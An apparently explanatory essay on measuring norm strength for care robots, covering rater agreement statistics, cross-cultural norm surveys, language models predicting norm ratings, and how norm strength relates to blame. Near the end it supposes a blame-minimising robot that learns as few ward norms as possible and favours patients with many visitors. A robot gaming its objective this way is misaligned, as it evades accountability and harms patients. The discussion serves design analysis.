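The drawback is having to assume that no number of weaker violations can outweigh a stronger one. Taken strictly, this also means that the smallest risk of breaking the strongest norm matters more than certainly breaking every other norm. The crime survey gives some reason to doubt that people think this way, at least about broad types of wrong. Respondents scored running a narcotics ring (33.8) above a case in which a woman fatally stabs her husband (27.9), so they did not place every killing above every other crime.

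A designer could use lexical ordering for a few norms, such as the one against injuring people, and weights for the others. The hospital would then need to decide what risk of injury is small enough for the robot to ignore, because a robot that ignored no risk could hardly move along a corridor.

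## How much do raters disagree, and whose ratings should count?

Averages of many people's ratings are dependable, but individual raters often differ a good deal. In one of Malle's studies, only about 35% of the variation in ratings of prescription words came from the words themselves. The rest came from differences between raters and from chance. A designer who turns averages into norm weights discards the differences between raters, and with them any information about who would object to the robot's choice.

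### Two measures of agreement

Malle reports two measures. The first is the correlation between one rater's answers and the group's averages, which he then averages over all raters. The second is the intraclass correlation ICC(2,1), which indicates how well one randomly chosen rater can stand in for another. It is the share of the total variance in the ratings that comes from the words:

ICC(2,1) = V_words / (V_words + V_raters + V_rest)

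V_raters is the variance due to some people giving higher numbers to everything. V_rest is the remaining variance, from causes such as a rater's personal understanding of "barred" or a misclick. The table gives both measures before and after Malle removed the raters whose answers correlated negatively with the group's.

| Study | Words | Rater with group, before | After | ICC, before | After | Removed |
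|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Prescription | .60 | .69 | .37 | .48 | 4 (9%) |
| Ranking | Prohibition | .76 | .88 | .59 | .79 | 5 (11%) |
| Rating | Prescription | .75 | .80 | .54 | .59 | 10 of 197 |
| Rating | Prohibition | .75 | .87 | .60 | .78 | 13 of 192 |
| Newcomer | Prescription | .57 | .73 | .35 | .50 | 15 of 101 |
| Newcomer | Prohibition | .68 | .71 | .48 | .51 | 3 of 95 |
| Newcomer | Permission | .51 | .63 | .26 | .38 | 22 of 186 |
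| Final | Both sides, both tasks | .74 to .83 | higher | .54 to .69 | higher | 8 of 190 |

A rater's correlation with the group and the ICC mostly measure the same thing, though the correlation is higher. If raters share one underlying order and differ only by random error, a rater's correlation with a large group is roughly the square root of the ICC. ICCs of .35 and .79 would therefore give correlations of about .59 and .89, and Malle found .57 and .88.

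For comparison, Malle calculated both measures for earlier data in which people judged how good or bad various behaviours were. The ICC was .46 for positive behaviours and .51 for negative ones. People seem to disagree roughly as much about deontic words as about how good or bad behaviours are.

### Removing the raters who disagree

Malle's rule automatically raises agreement because it selects raters by how well they agree. Suppose everyone had rated 12 words at random. Their correlations with any fixed order of the words would average zero, but about half would be above zero by luck. Removing the rest would leave an average of about .25. The "after" columns are therefore a poor guide to how much people in general agree, so it is safer to cite the "before" columns.

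The rule is easier to defend as a way of catching mistakes. Words have conventional meanings, so someone who puts "suggested" above "required" has more likely misread the scale than formed a minority opinion. The rating study's published figures allow a rough check. The 192 people who rated prohibitions had an average correlation of .75 with the group, and the 179 who remained after exclusions averaged .87. If removing the other 13 barely changed the group's averages, those 13 must have averaged about −.9, which is nearly the reverse of the group's order, so they probably read the scale upside down.

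The same calculation for the 15 people removed from the newcomer study gives about −.35. Either random clicking or a sincere but unusual understanding of the words would produce a similar value. If these 15 were clicking at random, about as many other random clickers would have scored above zero, and the rule would have kept them in the study.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by deciding whom to exclude without looking at their ratings. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, dropped participants who failed an attention check, finished suspiciously fast or didn't finish at all. This reduced their American sample from 481 to 301 and their Chinese sample from 648 to 435. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, analysed all 25,422 of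 their participants and then only the 15,599 who had passed an attention check. The main differences between societies were similar in both analyses. But pass rates varied widely between societies, so even a neutral check can remove a much larger share of participants from one society than from another.

Malle applied his rule for excluding raters only to words, and applying it to specific norms would be much riskier. If 15 of 101 patients rank a ward's norms in nearly the opposite order to everyone else, they may have misread the form, or they may want different things from the robot. Excluding their ratings would raise measured agreement, but it could also discard the real preferences of about one patient in seven.

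### How a reliable average hides disagreement

Malle didn't need the exclusions to get reliable averages. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, gives the reliability R of the mean of k raters when ρ is the reliability of a single rater:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = .35 and 50 raters, the numerator is 17.5 and the denominator is 18.15, so R is about .96. If a researcher asked another 50 people from the same population, the two sets of average ratings should correlate at about .96, even though one person's ratings predict another's poorly. For all 101 raters in the newcomer study, R is .98. Removing 15 of them left 86 and raised the ICC by .15, to .50, but it raised the reliability of the average by less than .01, to .99 when rounded.

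As the number of raters grows, R approaches 1 for any ρ above zero. Even if ρ were .05, an average over 400 people would have a reliability of about .95. High reliability therefore means that a new sample would give much the same average, but individual raters may still disagree a great deal.

Suppose 50 people on each of two wards rate the norm "do not interrupt a private conversation" from 1 to 11. On the first ward, everyone gives it a 6. On the second, 25 people give it a 2 and 25 give it a 10, so the mean is also 6. Everyone on both wards gives delivering medication on time a 7. A planner that uses the means will make the care robot interrupt conversations on both wards to deliver medication on time. Everyone on the first ward would accept that, but half the people on the second consider the interruption three points worse than the delay.

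A confidence interval for the mean rating does little to show that raters disagree. On the second ward it runs from about 4.9 to 7.1, a width that a designer could easily attribute to a small sample. The standard deviation is more informative, at 0 on the first ward and about 4 on the second, and counting how many raters gave each answer would reveal the two opposing groups.

### Differences between societies

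Fifty raters are enough to rank words, but they are less adequate for telling whether one society is stricter than another about the same behaviour, because those differences are smaller. The best data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 90 societies in which people rated 15 behaviours in each of ten situations, for example singing in a library. The ratings, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, measure appropriateness, which is only a substitute for norm strength.

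Ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. The researchers scored how far people put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity, and this score accounted for 57% of the variation in overall permissiveness across 71 societies. Each extra point on this score went with ratings 0.28 higher. Ethiopia scored lowest and Sweden highest, and the 3.2 points between them predict a gap of about 0.9 on the five-point rating range. But the societies with more permissive norms overall were relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour, so a designer could not adapt a robot to a new country by multiplying all its weights by one national factor.

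Each society's average for a scenario came from about 54 ratings. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) split the respondents into halves, applied the Spearman–Brown formula and found that about a fifth of the variation between societies in these averages was sampling noise, which corresponds to a reliability of about .8. Applied in reverse, the formula gives a reliability of about .07 for a single rater, so one person's opinion of singing in libraries is very weak evidence of how her society differs from others.

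Norms also change slowly. A 2011 study by Michele Gelfand and colleagues compared "tight" cultures, which have strong norms and punish deviation, with "loose" ones. It included ratings of 12 of the same behaviours, collected between 2000 and 2003 from 111 to 312 people in each society. Twenty years after those ratings were collected, the average across the 22 societies in the main comparison had fallen by 0.34 points for flirting and risen by 0.56 for crying, but the ratings were much the same overall.

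Societies also differ in how they react to violations. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people to rate ten behaviours, such as listening to music at a funeral, and the possible responses to each. In every society, the less appropriate people found a behaviour, the more appropriate they found it to confront the person, avoid them or gossip about them. But in societies where people disapproved more of physical confrontation and ostracism, they approved more of gossip. A robot that judged norm strength by how often people openly object would underestimate it in those societies, because people would complain later, out of its hearing.

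Li and colleagues asked American and Chinese participants to rate possible robot actions in 15 domestic scenarios from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The last column gives partial eta squared, here the share of the variance in ratings associated with the participant's country.

| Robot's action | US mean | Chinese mean | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing about a guest's possible food allergy | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39.0% |
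| Interrupt dinner to tell everyone about it | 4.49 | 3.56 | 5.7% |
| Enter the bathroom at once in an emergency | 5.35 | 4.56 | 3.9% |
| Knock first in that emergency | 4.32 | 4.79 | 1.5% |
| Comment tactfully on someone's outfit | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10.0% |

In the bathroom scenario, the average ratings of the two actions favour a different one in each country. Yet country accounts for less than 4% of the variance in either rating, so nearly all the disagreement about whether a robot should knock is between people in the same country.

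The allergy result is by far the largest difference, but it may reflect perceived risk rather than different norms. Li and colleagues suggest that people in Asia encounter fewer food allergies and take them less seriously. If so, Chinese participants may care just as much about a guest's safety but perceive less danger. The robot would then need a more accurate estimate of the risk, and giving its safety norm a lower weight in China would be a mistake.

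Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that robots for Chinese users should treat social conventions such as knocking as stronger norms. The evidence is modest. The Chinese participants were about ten years younger on average and more often women. They may also have used the scale more cautiously, since their average rating was closer to the midpoint in seven of the ten between-country comparisons the paper reports.

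### Can a language model replace the raters?

Language models predict average American ratings very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the average ratings of 555 scenarios. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, on a scale from 0 to 9, from a pool of 555 Americans. GPT-4.5 missed by 0.68 points on average, and its predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96% of participants, even after the researchers rounded the predictions to whole numbers.

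This comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own judgments. Anyone who sincerely disagreed with the majority counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people judge whether something is appropriate, they are largely reporting what they think the shared standard is. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), answers the objection better, because 320 people, like the models, had to estimate American norms. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person.

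The models tend to make the same mistakes, though. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, perhaps because they were thinking of hymns and prayers. Claude and Gemini also rated it too low. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from .29 to .60 and averaged .49. When raters err independently, their errors cancel out as more of them join. With errors that correlate at .49, averaging many similar models would still leave about half of the error variance, so a designer can't use them to replace a large group of people.

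Models do much worse on differences between societies. In a 2026 study, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the averages from the 90-society survey. The predicted differences between societies were on average only 43% to 49% as large as the real ones. For a typical scenario, the models' predictions correlated with the real pattern across societies at only .23 to .33. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary acts such as talking. Prompts in the local language helped a little. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers that most resembled their predictions for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was the second-closest match. A robot maker who doesn't name a country would therefore probably get ratings close to the model's predictions for the United States.

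Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a similar bias in another study, in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations.

A model that predicts average ratings well may also fail to represent disagreement. The American and 90-society tests scored the models only on averages, so a model that answered 6 for both wards in the earlier example would get full marks despite missing the split on the second ward. Asking it many times would not reveal the split, because its answers vary due to randomness in the model, not differences between people. In the 90-society test, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the four models (reliability of .94 over repeated queries), but its answers had the lowest correlation with the real differences between societies.

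Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, in *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, criticise a similar habit in tests of common sense, which use a single "correct" label as if everyone thought alike. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, compare models with people on several measures, including uncertainty and the majority's choice. They find that people agreed less in scenarios set within one country than in cross-cultural ones, and conclude that a single national label is misleading. For norm weights, the obvious test would be whether a model can predict what percentage of people choose each point on the scale. Until a model passes it, designers can use models to draft a list of ratings but still need ratings from people to find out where a community is divided.

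### Whose ratings should set the weights?

The mean rating across a whole population is the easiest source of weights to obtain and the hardest for any one group to distort. It is also a sensible starting point for a robot in a new place, since everyday norms vary more between situations than between societies. But the mean can hide a split like the one on the second ward, and the people sampled are often just those who were easy to recruit. In the 90-society survey, 70% of the respondents who gave their status were students, and the average age was 27. Hospital patients are mostly older and may feel differently about interruptions.

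Ratings from the local community fit the definition of a norm better, because a norm is something a particular community demands, but it is hard to get enough of them. Suppose eight nurses on a ward give the norm against interrupting an average of 4, while the national average is 6. If the reliability of a single rater is .07, the figure for differences between societies, the average of eight nurses has a reliability of about .4. A statistician would move the estimate only 40% of the way from the national figure to the ward's, to 5.2. Wards in one country probably differ less than whole societies do, so even 40% may be too far. A local community can also have bad norms. If the staff on one ward readily interrupt confused patients but not others, a robot that learned from them would do the same.

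A third possibility is to ask the people whom the robot's actions affect, such as the patients. They bear the consequences, and some norms exist mainly to protect them. If a patient says that she never minds an interruption, the robot has a good reason to give her privacy less weight, though her daughter is part of the conversation too. But affected people have interests of their own. Li and colleagues asked whether a robot that had witnessed an accident should always tell an investigator the truth. American participants agreed less when asked to imagine that they were responsible for the accident (3.99) than when they were not (4.70). A robot that took its weights only from its owner could protect the owner at a stranger's expense. Some patients are also too ill to answer. It would be reasonable to let people waive norms that protect only themselves, and to base the weights of other norms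 on ratings from a wider group.

The robot could also store the whole distribution of ratings instead of one number. On the ward where half the people answered 2 and half answered 10, it could detect the split and ask the patient, or choose the action that the fewest people would strongly object to. The designer could later recalculate the weights for a different group without running a new survey. Somebody must still decide whether the planner should follow the majority, avoid the most serious objections or minimise the average penalty, because those rules can recommend different actions from the same ratings.

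Distributions also require more data. With 50 raters, an estimate that half of them hold a view has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Separate distributions for each norm aren't enough to settle a conflict between norms. Suppose half of the patients rate privacy at 4 and half at 8, while half rate punctual delivery at 3 and half at 7. If the patients who rated privacy at 8 also rated delivery at 7, everyone puts privacy first by one point. If they rated delivery at 3 instead, the other half of the patients put delivery first by three points. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to ask the same people about both norms and keep each person's answers together.

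## Do ratings of norm strength predict blame?

Norm strength probably affects how much blame a violation can bring, but the blame a particular person gets also depends on causation, intention and reasons. More narrowly, Malle expects his word scale to predict how bad or wrong people consider a violation and how harsh they think the sanctions should be. None of his four studies tested this, because participants judged only words.

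The difference matters to a designer who wants to check a robot's norm weights. Suppose people hardly blame a nurse who gave a patient the wrong drug because a pharmacist had mislabelled the bottle. The designer would be wrong to conclude that the norm against giving wrong drugs is weak.

### Four kinds of moral judgment

In his 2021 review, Malle distinguishes four kinds of moral judgment, which draw on different information.

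| Judgment | Usually about | What people consider | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | anything | behaviour, outcome | "It's bad that she missed her tablet." |
| Norm judgment | an intentional action, before anyone performs it | the action | "You must not interrupt them." |
| Wrongness | an intentional action that someone has performed | the action, the person's mental states | "It was wrong to interrupt them." |
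| Blame | a person, for an action or an unintended outcome | outcome, causation, intention, reasons, preventability | "He deserves blame for the missed tablet." |

He treats punishment separately from blame. In several studies, people's blame judgments determined how much punishment they recommended, so punishment is less directly related to norm strength than blame is.

A strength rating is a norm judgment because it concerns what a community demands before anyone has acted. People rarely make such judgments in degrees in ordinary speech. Malle searched a billion-word collection of American English and found "bad" 216 times more often in phrases that express a degree, such as "pretty bad", than in categorical ones. The ratio for "permissible" and other norm words was between 0.2 and 1.5.

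This finding is compatible with the claim that norms come in degrees, because a speaker can express a weaker prohibition by saying "frowned upon" instead of "slightly forbidden". Still, participants who rate how forbidden something is on a questionnaire may have to give a kind of answer that people seldom give.

Norm judgments can also differ from wrongness judgments. In a 2015 study that Malle describes, participants read about a runaway train that will kill several people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. When asked in advance, 65% said that diverting the train was permissible and 35% did not. When other participants learned that the person had diverted it, 49% called the decision morally wrong. People mostly explained their permissibility answers by the consequences, while those who judged wrongness referred more to norms and to what the person was thinking.

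Only 15% thought it was wrong to leave the train alone. This matters for comparing prescriptions with prohibitions, because the person who does nothing fails to save lives, while the person who acts kills someone. People may judge failures to act more leniently, or they may think that nobody has a duty to divert the train, in which case leaving it alone breaks no strong prescription.

Malle's prediction covers both badness and wrongness, and these can differ too. In an experiment by Linke, people judged a theft of clothes worth $1,000. Whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner affected how bad they considered the theft, but not how wrong. That would make wrongness the better measure for testing norm strength, since the norm against theft was the same in each case. However, *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies in which people found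 the same act less wrong when a relative or friend had committed it.

### From a broken norm to blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose the Path Model, in which people reach a blame judgment through a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question.

Suppose a patient does not get her noon tablet. An observer notices that this breaks a norm and asks whether anyone caused it. If a power cut stopped the lift, the observer may be annoyed but has nobody to blame. If a nurse caused it, the observer asks whether he did so on purpose. If he did, the observer asks why, and will blame him a little if the patient had just shown signs of an allergic reaction, but a lot if he wanted to finish his coffee. If he did not do it on purpose, the observer asks whether it was his job to make sure the patient got the tablet and whether he could have. A nurse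 who forgot will get some blame, but one who was stuck in the lift with the tablet will get very little.

In his later review, Malle describes the hypothesis that people start from an initial amount of blame, which depends partly on the seriousness of the violated norm. The other information then raises or lowers it. The Path Model has no numbers, but a simple formula can illustrate what follows if this is roughly right:

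blame = norm weight × responsibility

Here responsibility runs from 0, for someone with a complete excuse or justification, to 1, for someone who breaks the norm on purpose and without a good reason.

The nurse with the mislabelled bottle did something "forbidden", which has a weight of 0.96 in the linear conversion from an earlier section. But she did not mean to, and she had read the label. If her responsibility is 0.1, her blame is 0.96 × 0.1, or about 0.10. A second nurse interrupted a shift handover to tell a joke, which is only "frowned upon" and has a weight of 0.33. He did it on purpose and had no excuse, so his responsibility is 1 and his blame is 0.33, more than three times hers. Her blame would exceed his only if her responsibility were above 0.33 / 0.96, or about 0.34, as it might be if she had noticed that the tablets were the wrong colour and given them anyway.

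The responsibility values in this example are invented, and people may not multiply at all, but several experiments support the general pattern. According to Malle's review, people assign more blame for a failed attempt to cause harm than for accidental harm. In a study by Guglielmo and Malle, blame was lowest for people who only thought about breaking a norm, higher for those who wanted to, and highest for those who intended to.

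In experiments by Monroe and Malle, participants who received new and relevant information about a violation changed their blame judgments accordingly in about 2.5 seconds. Good reasons reduced blame, and bad reasons could increase it. In many other kinds of judgment, people's first answer pulls their later answers towards it, but Monroe and Malle found no sign of this for blame. If the first impression reflects norm strength, then people are quite willing to revise it. A researcher who wants to detect the effect of norm strength should therefore ask for blame judgments both before and after offering excuses.

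Blame also depends on outcomes. Kupfer and colleagues report that the same reckless act draws more blame when it causes severe harm than when it causes minor harm. They report that judgments of wrongness depend mostly on what the person believed and wanted. Worse outcomes draw more blame partly because people infer more carelessness from them. Kneer and Machery found that people also recommended harsher penalties for severe harm when perceived negligence was the same.

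Blame also depends on who is judging. In a study of strong political partisans in the United States, Monroe and Malle found that learning that a violation was accidental or had a good reason reduced blame less if the violator belonged to the other side. Participants who were distracted or short of mental resources judged accidental harm more harshly, even though they could still tell it was accidental. In another study, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to a wrongdoer's mental states than people in eight small-scale societies did. Two communities could therefore hold a norm equally strongly and still differ greatly in how much they blame someone for the same accident.

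### What similar ratings show

The closest evidence linking how forbidden an act is to how much blame it brings comes from studies that asked about the same violations in different words. Malle describes one by O'Hara and colleagues, in which people gave highly similar ratings whether they judged violations as "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found no difference in average ratings between questions about wrongness, blame, impermissibility, unacceptability and what someone should do.

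Malle suspects that the method made the questions about prohibition and blame look more alike than they are, so these results may not show that a designer could use ratings of prohibition to predict blame. The violations had already happened, and participants answered every question on a rating scale. They may have treated "forbidden" as another way to express disapproval of what the person had done. When people rate norm strength, they judge what a community demands in general, without considering a particular violation or violator.

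Equal averages are also weak evidence that strength ratings predict blame. Suppose people rate the strength of three norms as 9, 6 and 3, and the blame for breaking them as 3, 6 and 9. Both sets average 6, even though the strongest norm brings the least blame. To show prediction, researchers have to check whether the two ratings match for each norm.

A correlation across norms would be better evidence, but it also has limits if it is computed from averages. Strength and blame might rise together over a list that runs from humming in a corridor to poisoning a patient, even if strength doesn't help predict which of two similarly strong norms people will blame a robot more for breaking. Most conflicts a robot faces will probably be between norms of similar strength. A correlation across people would be more misleading still, because someone who tends to give high ratings will give them for both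 strength and blame.

### Does a stronger norm make the violator more of a cause?

Judging who caused an outcome is one step in assigning blame, so norm strength could affect blame by changing whom people regard as the cause. Earlier experiments on causation mostly compared an agent who broke a norm with one who did not. García Olier and Kneer instead varied the norm's strictness, its explicitness or the punishment attached to it, and found that each affected perceived causation.

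This evidence is useful because the experimenters changed norm strength instead of just measuring it. But how explicit a norm is and how it is punished, like how official its wording sounds, can differ from how strongly people demand that others follow it.

Whether the result is also evidence about blame depends on why norms affect causal judgments. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, give the example of Mark, who is rollerblading on a footpath behind Lauren. A cat startles her, she steps in his way and they collide. Most people say the cat caused the accident. If a rule forbids rollerblading on the footpath, most say Mark caused it, although nothing else about the accident has changed.

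Güver and Kneer describe four explanations. People may imagine Mark following the rule and notice that there would have been no collision. They may interpret "Did Mark cause the accident?" as a question about whether he is accountable. The ordinary concept of a cause may itself include responsibility. Or people may want to blame Mark for breaking the rule and exaggerate his causal role to justify blaming him.

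According to every explanation except the one about imagined alternatives, the causal ratings partly reflect responsibility or blame. If one of these explanations is correct, García Olier's results are indirect evidence that stronger norms lead to more blame. If people are only imagining alternatives, norm strength may still affect blame, since a person who seems more of a cause is easier to blame. A study would have to measure blame to find out.

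Güver and Kneer tested these explanations in five experiments with 2,688 participants, using rules that had nothing to do with the harm. One rule required rollerbladers to wear helmets, which is sensible, but breaking it does not make a collision with a pedestrian more likely. Another banned rollerblading in a grey shirt, which has no sensible purpose. Participants still judged people who broke such rules to be more of a cause of the harm. The violator's knowledge or desire, and whether the harm was foreseeable, did not explain the effect. Güver and Kneer conclude that a desire to blame rule-breakers biases causal judgments.

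If the findings are right, breaking a norm seems to prompt blame, as Malle's prediction requires. But breaking a pointless rule can prompt some blame too, so part of the effect may come from disobedience itself. An experiment that compares a violation only with no violation can't separate the effect of disobedience from that of norm strength. To do that, it would need to compare violations of weak rules and strong norms that are equally relevant to the harm.

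### Punishment in everyday life

Researchers could avoid questionnaires by observing how often people object to violations, but people often don't object at all. Malle cites a field study in which fewer than 15% of people asked a stranger to pick up litter, and another in which up to 50% enforced the silence rule in train carriages. Malle attributes the higher rate to the safety of having bystanders around, so the difference doesn't show that silence on trains is the stronger norm.

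People also act differently from how they say they would. In principle, they approve of confronting a restaurant customer who mistreats the staff, but when faced with a real case, most expressed their disapproval to the victim instead. In an experiment with money, about 40% of participants said they would later punish an unfair player, but far fewer did so if they could avoid it.

How people respond also depends on the options they have. When they can send a disapproving note, they take less money from the offender. Many prefer to compensate the victim or warn others if the experiment allows it. When researchers let people punish an insult with a blast of unpleasant noise, the victims did so, their friends did so to a lesser extent, and strangers didn't, even though the insult broke the same norm each time.

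Punishment therefore depends on risk, burden, opportunity and loyalty as well as norm strength. A failure to find more punishment for more serious violations would not refute Malle's prediction, because people might privately disapprove more but keep quiet. Private judgments of wrongness or blame would test the prediction more fairly. Observed punishment indicates what will happen to someone who breaks a norm, and breaking a weak norm may bring more punishment than breaking a strong one if people can safely complain about it.

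### Do the judgments transfer to robots?

Even if ratings predict blame for people, a designer needs to know whether they also predict blame for robots. Malle reports experiments from 2019 and 2021 in which either a human or a machine faced a moral dilemma. People accepted different justifications for humans and machines, and this difference was reflected in their blame judgments but not in their judgments of what the agent should do.

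Suppose a doctor tells a nurse not to disturb a patient and gives a care robot the same order. Both deliver her medication late as a result. People might apply the same norm to both, agreeing that each should have delivered it on time, but blame the nurse less because he was afraid of losing his job.

If that pattern is general, it gives designers some reason to use ratings collected about people and to be cautious about using blame. But a judgment about what an agent should do in a dilemma shows only which option people prefer, not how strong either norm is. People could agree that both the nurse and the robot should deliver the medication, yet consider the duty far stronger for the robot because it has nothing else to do. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to ask how strong the same norm is for each.

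The Path Model assumes that whoever is blamed has intentions, reasons, duties and abilities. An observer who doesn't think of a robot this way may blame a person instead, such as the programmer, the nurse who sent it or the hospital manager. If a survey asks only how much blame the robot deserves, she may answer "none" even when it has broken a very strong norm. The survey should let her divide the blame among everyone involved.

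She might also care less about what the robot intended. Kupfer and colleagues point out that the law often ignores mental states for dangerous activities and defective products, partly to put the burden on whoever is best placed to avoid the risk. If people judge robots similarly, blame would depend more on the harm done than it does for a person, and an honest mistake would be a weaker excuse. This is speculation, but it is easy to test by describing the same accident with a human and with a robot.

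### A fair test

A good test would measure norm strength and blame in different people. If the same people gave both ratings, a habit of giving high numbers or a wish to appear consistent could create a link between them. One group might rate 60 norms, from trivial to grave, half of them prescriptions and half prohibitions. Raters should judge how strongly the community demands the behaviour in a specific setting. The norms should cover several areas of morality, because Malle notes that people may distinguish more degrees for harm than for loyalty or sanctity.

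A second group would read about someone who breaks one of these norms and rate how much blame that person deserves. In the first version, every violator would know the norm, break it on purpose, and have no special reason or excuse. Violations that go on for some time, such as loud talking, should all last equally long.

Matching the cases is difficult because readers fill in missing details, as raters of crimes did. In a 1992 experiment by Alicke, which Güver and Kneer discuss, a driver had an accident while speeding home to keep his parents from finding either cocaine or an anniversary present. People considered him more of a cause of the accident if he was hiding cocaine. Sytsma later found that people also thought he was a worse driver in that case. Researchers should therefore ask participants what they assumed about the violator's intentions, care and ability.

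Researchers also can't give every violation the same outcome. Giving a patient the wrong tablets can be fatal, while interrupting a handover usually isn't, and this difference in harm is a large part of why the norms differ in strength. A third group should therefore rate the likely harm of each violation. If harm alone predicts blame as well as harm and norm strength together, the strength ratings don't improve the prediction, and a designer could ask people only about harm.

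The researchers would fit the relation between strength and blame on 40 of the norms, then use it to predict the blame for the other 20, because a formula with enough adjustable parts can fit any data used to build it. They could compare its average error with the error from always guessing the overall mean, and with the error from harm ratings alone. They could also check whether it orders the norms correctly within each of the 190 pairs that the 20 norms form, since a robot that must break one of two norms mostly needs that order. Results for pairs close in strength should be reported separately, since almost any scale would rank poisoning above humming.

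Noise limits how well even perfect ratings could do. If the average strength ratings have reliability R_s and the average blame ratings have reliability R_b, the highest correlation to expect between them is

√(R_s × R_b)

If each group has ten raters per norm and a single-rater reliability of .35, as for prescription words in Malle's newcomer study, the average ratings from both groups have a reliability of about .84. The observed correlation between them would then be about .84 even if strength determined blame completely. With 50 raters per norm in each group, it would be about .96.

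Next, the researchers could vary excuses. If people multiply norm strength by responsibility, an excuse that halves responsibility removes 0.48 points of blame for a "forbidden" act and about 0.17 for a "frowned upon" one. If they subtract a fixed amount for an excuse, the reduction should be the same for both acts. A designer would learn more from either result about how people combine norm strength and responsibility than from a single correlation.

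Malle also suggests that the scale might explain moral disagreement, if one person considers a norm stronger than another does. Testing this requires the same people to rate both strength and blame, because averages from separate groups can't show whether a patient who puts more weight on privacy than her neighbours do also blames an interruption more than they do. The two sets of ratings could be collected two weeks apart to make it harder for people to remember their answers.

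The most useful version for robotics would involve norm conflicts. Participants would read that a robot interrupted a private conversation to deliver medication on time, or delivered it late to avoid interrupting. Each violation has a justification, which is better when the other norm is stronger. If the ratings predict blame, the robot should get less blame for breaking the weaker norm, and the difference in blame should grow with the difference in rated strength. A version with a human nurse would show whether the same ratings predict blame for both humans and robots.

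### Should a robot try to avoid blame?

Blame has some advantages as a standard for norm weights. It is closer to what a hospital would face if its robot behaved badly than answers to a questionnaire about words are. People also have to justify it. Malle and colleagues argue that people can call an act "just wrong" without explaining why, but that when they blame someone, they must be able to point to evidence about what that person did, knew or could have prevented. Others can then correct them if they have the facts wrong.

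But people assign blame after they know the outcome, while a robot's planner has to choose an action beforehand. If a designer bases the weight for a risky shortcut on the blame people assign after a fatal accident, the weight already accounts for the death. Adding a separate penalty for the risk of death would count it twice and make the robot too cautious.

A robot that tried to minimise blame could also learn to behave badly. Güver and Kneer cite work by Kirfel and Phillips in which people who broke a norm unknowingly were seen as no more a cause of the outcome than people who complied. If ignorance protects robots in the same way, the robot could reduce blame by learning as few of the ward's norms as possible. It might also take more care with patients who have many visitors, since Kupfer and colleagues report that people judge a wrong more harshly when the victim is their relative.

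Wrongness judgments avoid part of this trouble because they depend less on the outcome, though a good reason can still excuse a breach. Norm judgments fit the planner best because people make them before the act, which is also when the robot has to decide. It therefore makes more sense to take the weights from strength ratings and use blame as a check, only for deliberate violations without an excuse.

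When ratings of a norm's strength differ from how much people blame violators, a designer should find out why before changing the norm's weight. If people rate a norm as strong but hardly blame anyone who breaks it, the rating may reflect only an official rule, and the designer should lower the weight. The designer should raise it if people blame violators severely but rate the norm as weak because no rule covers it.
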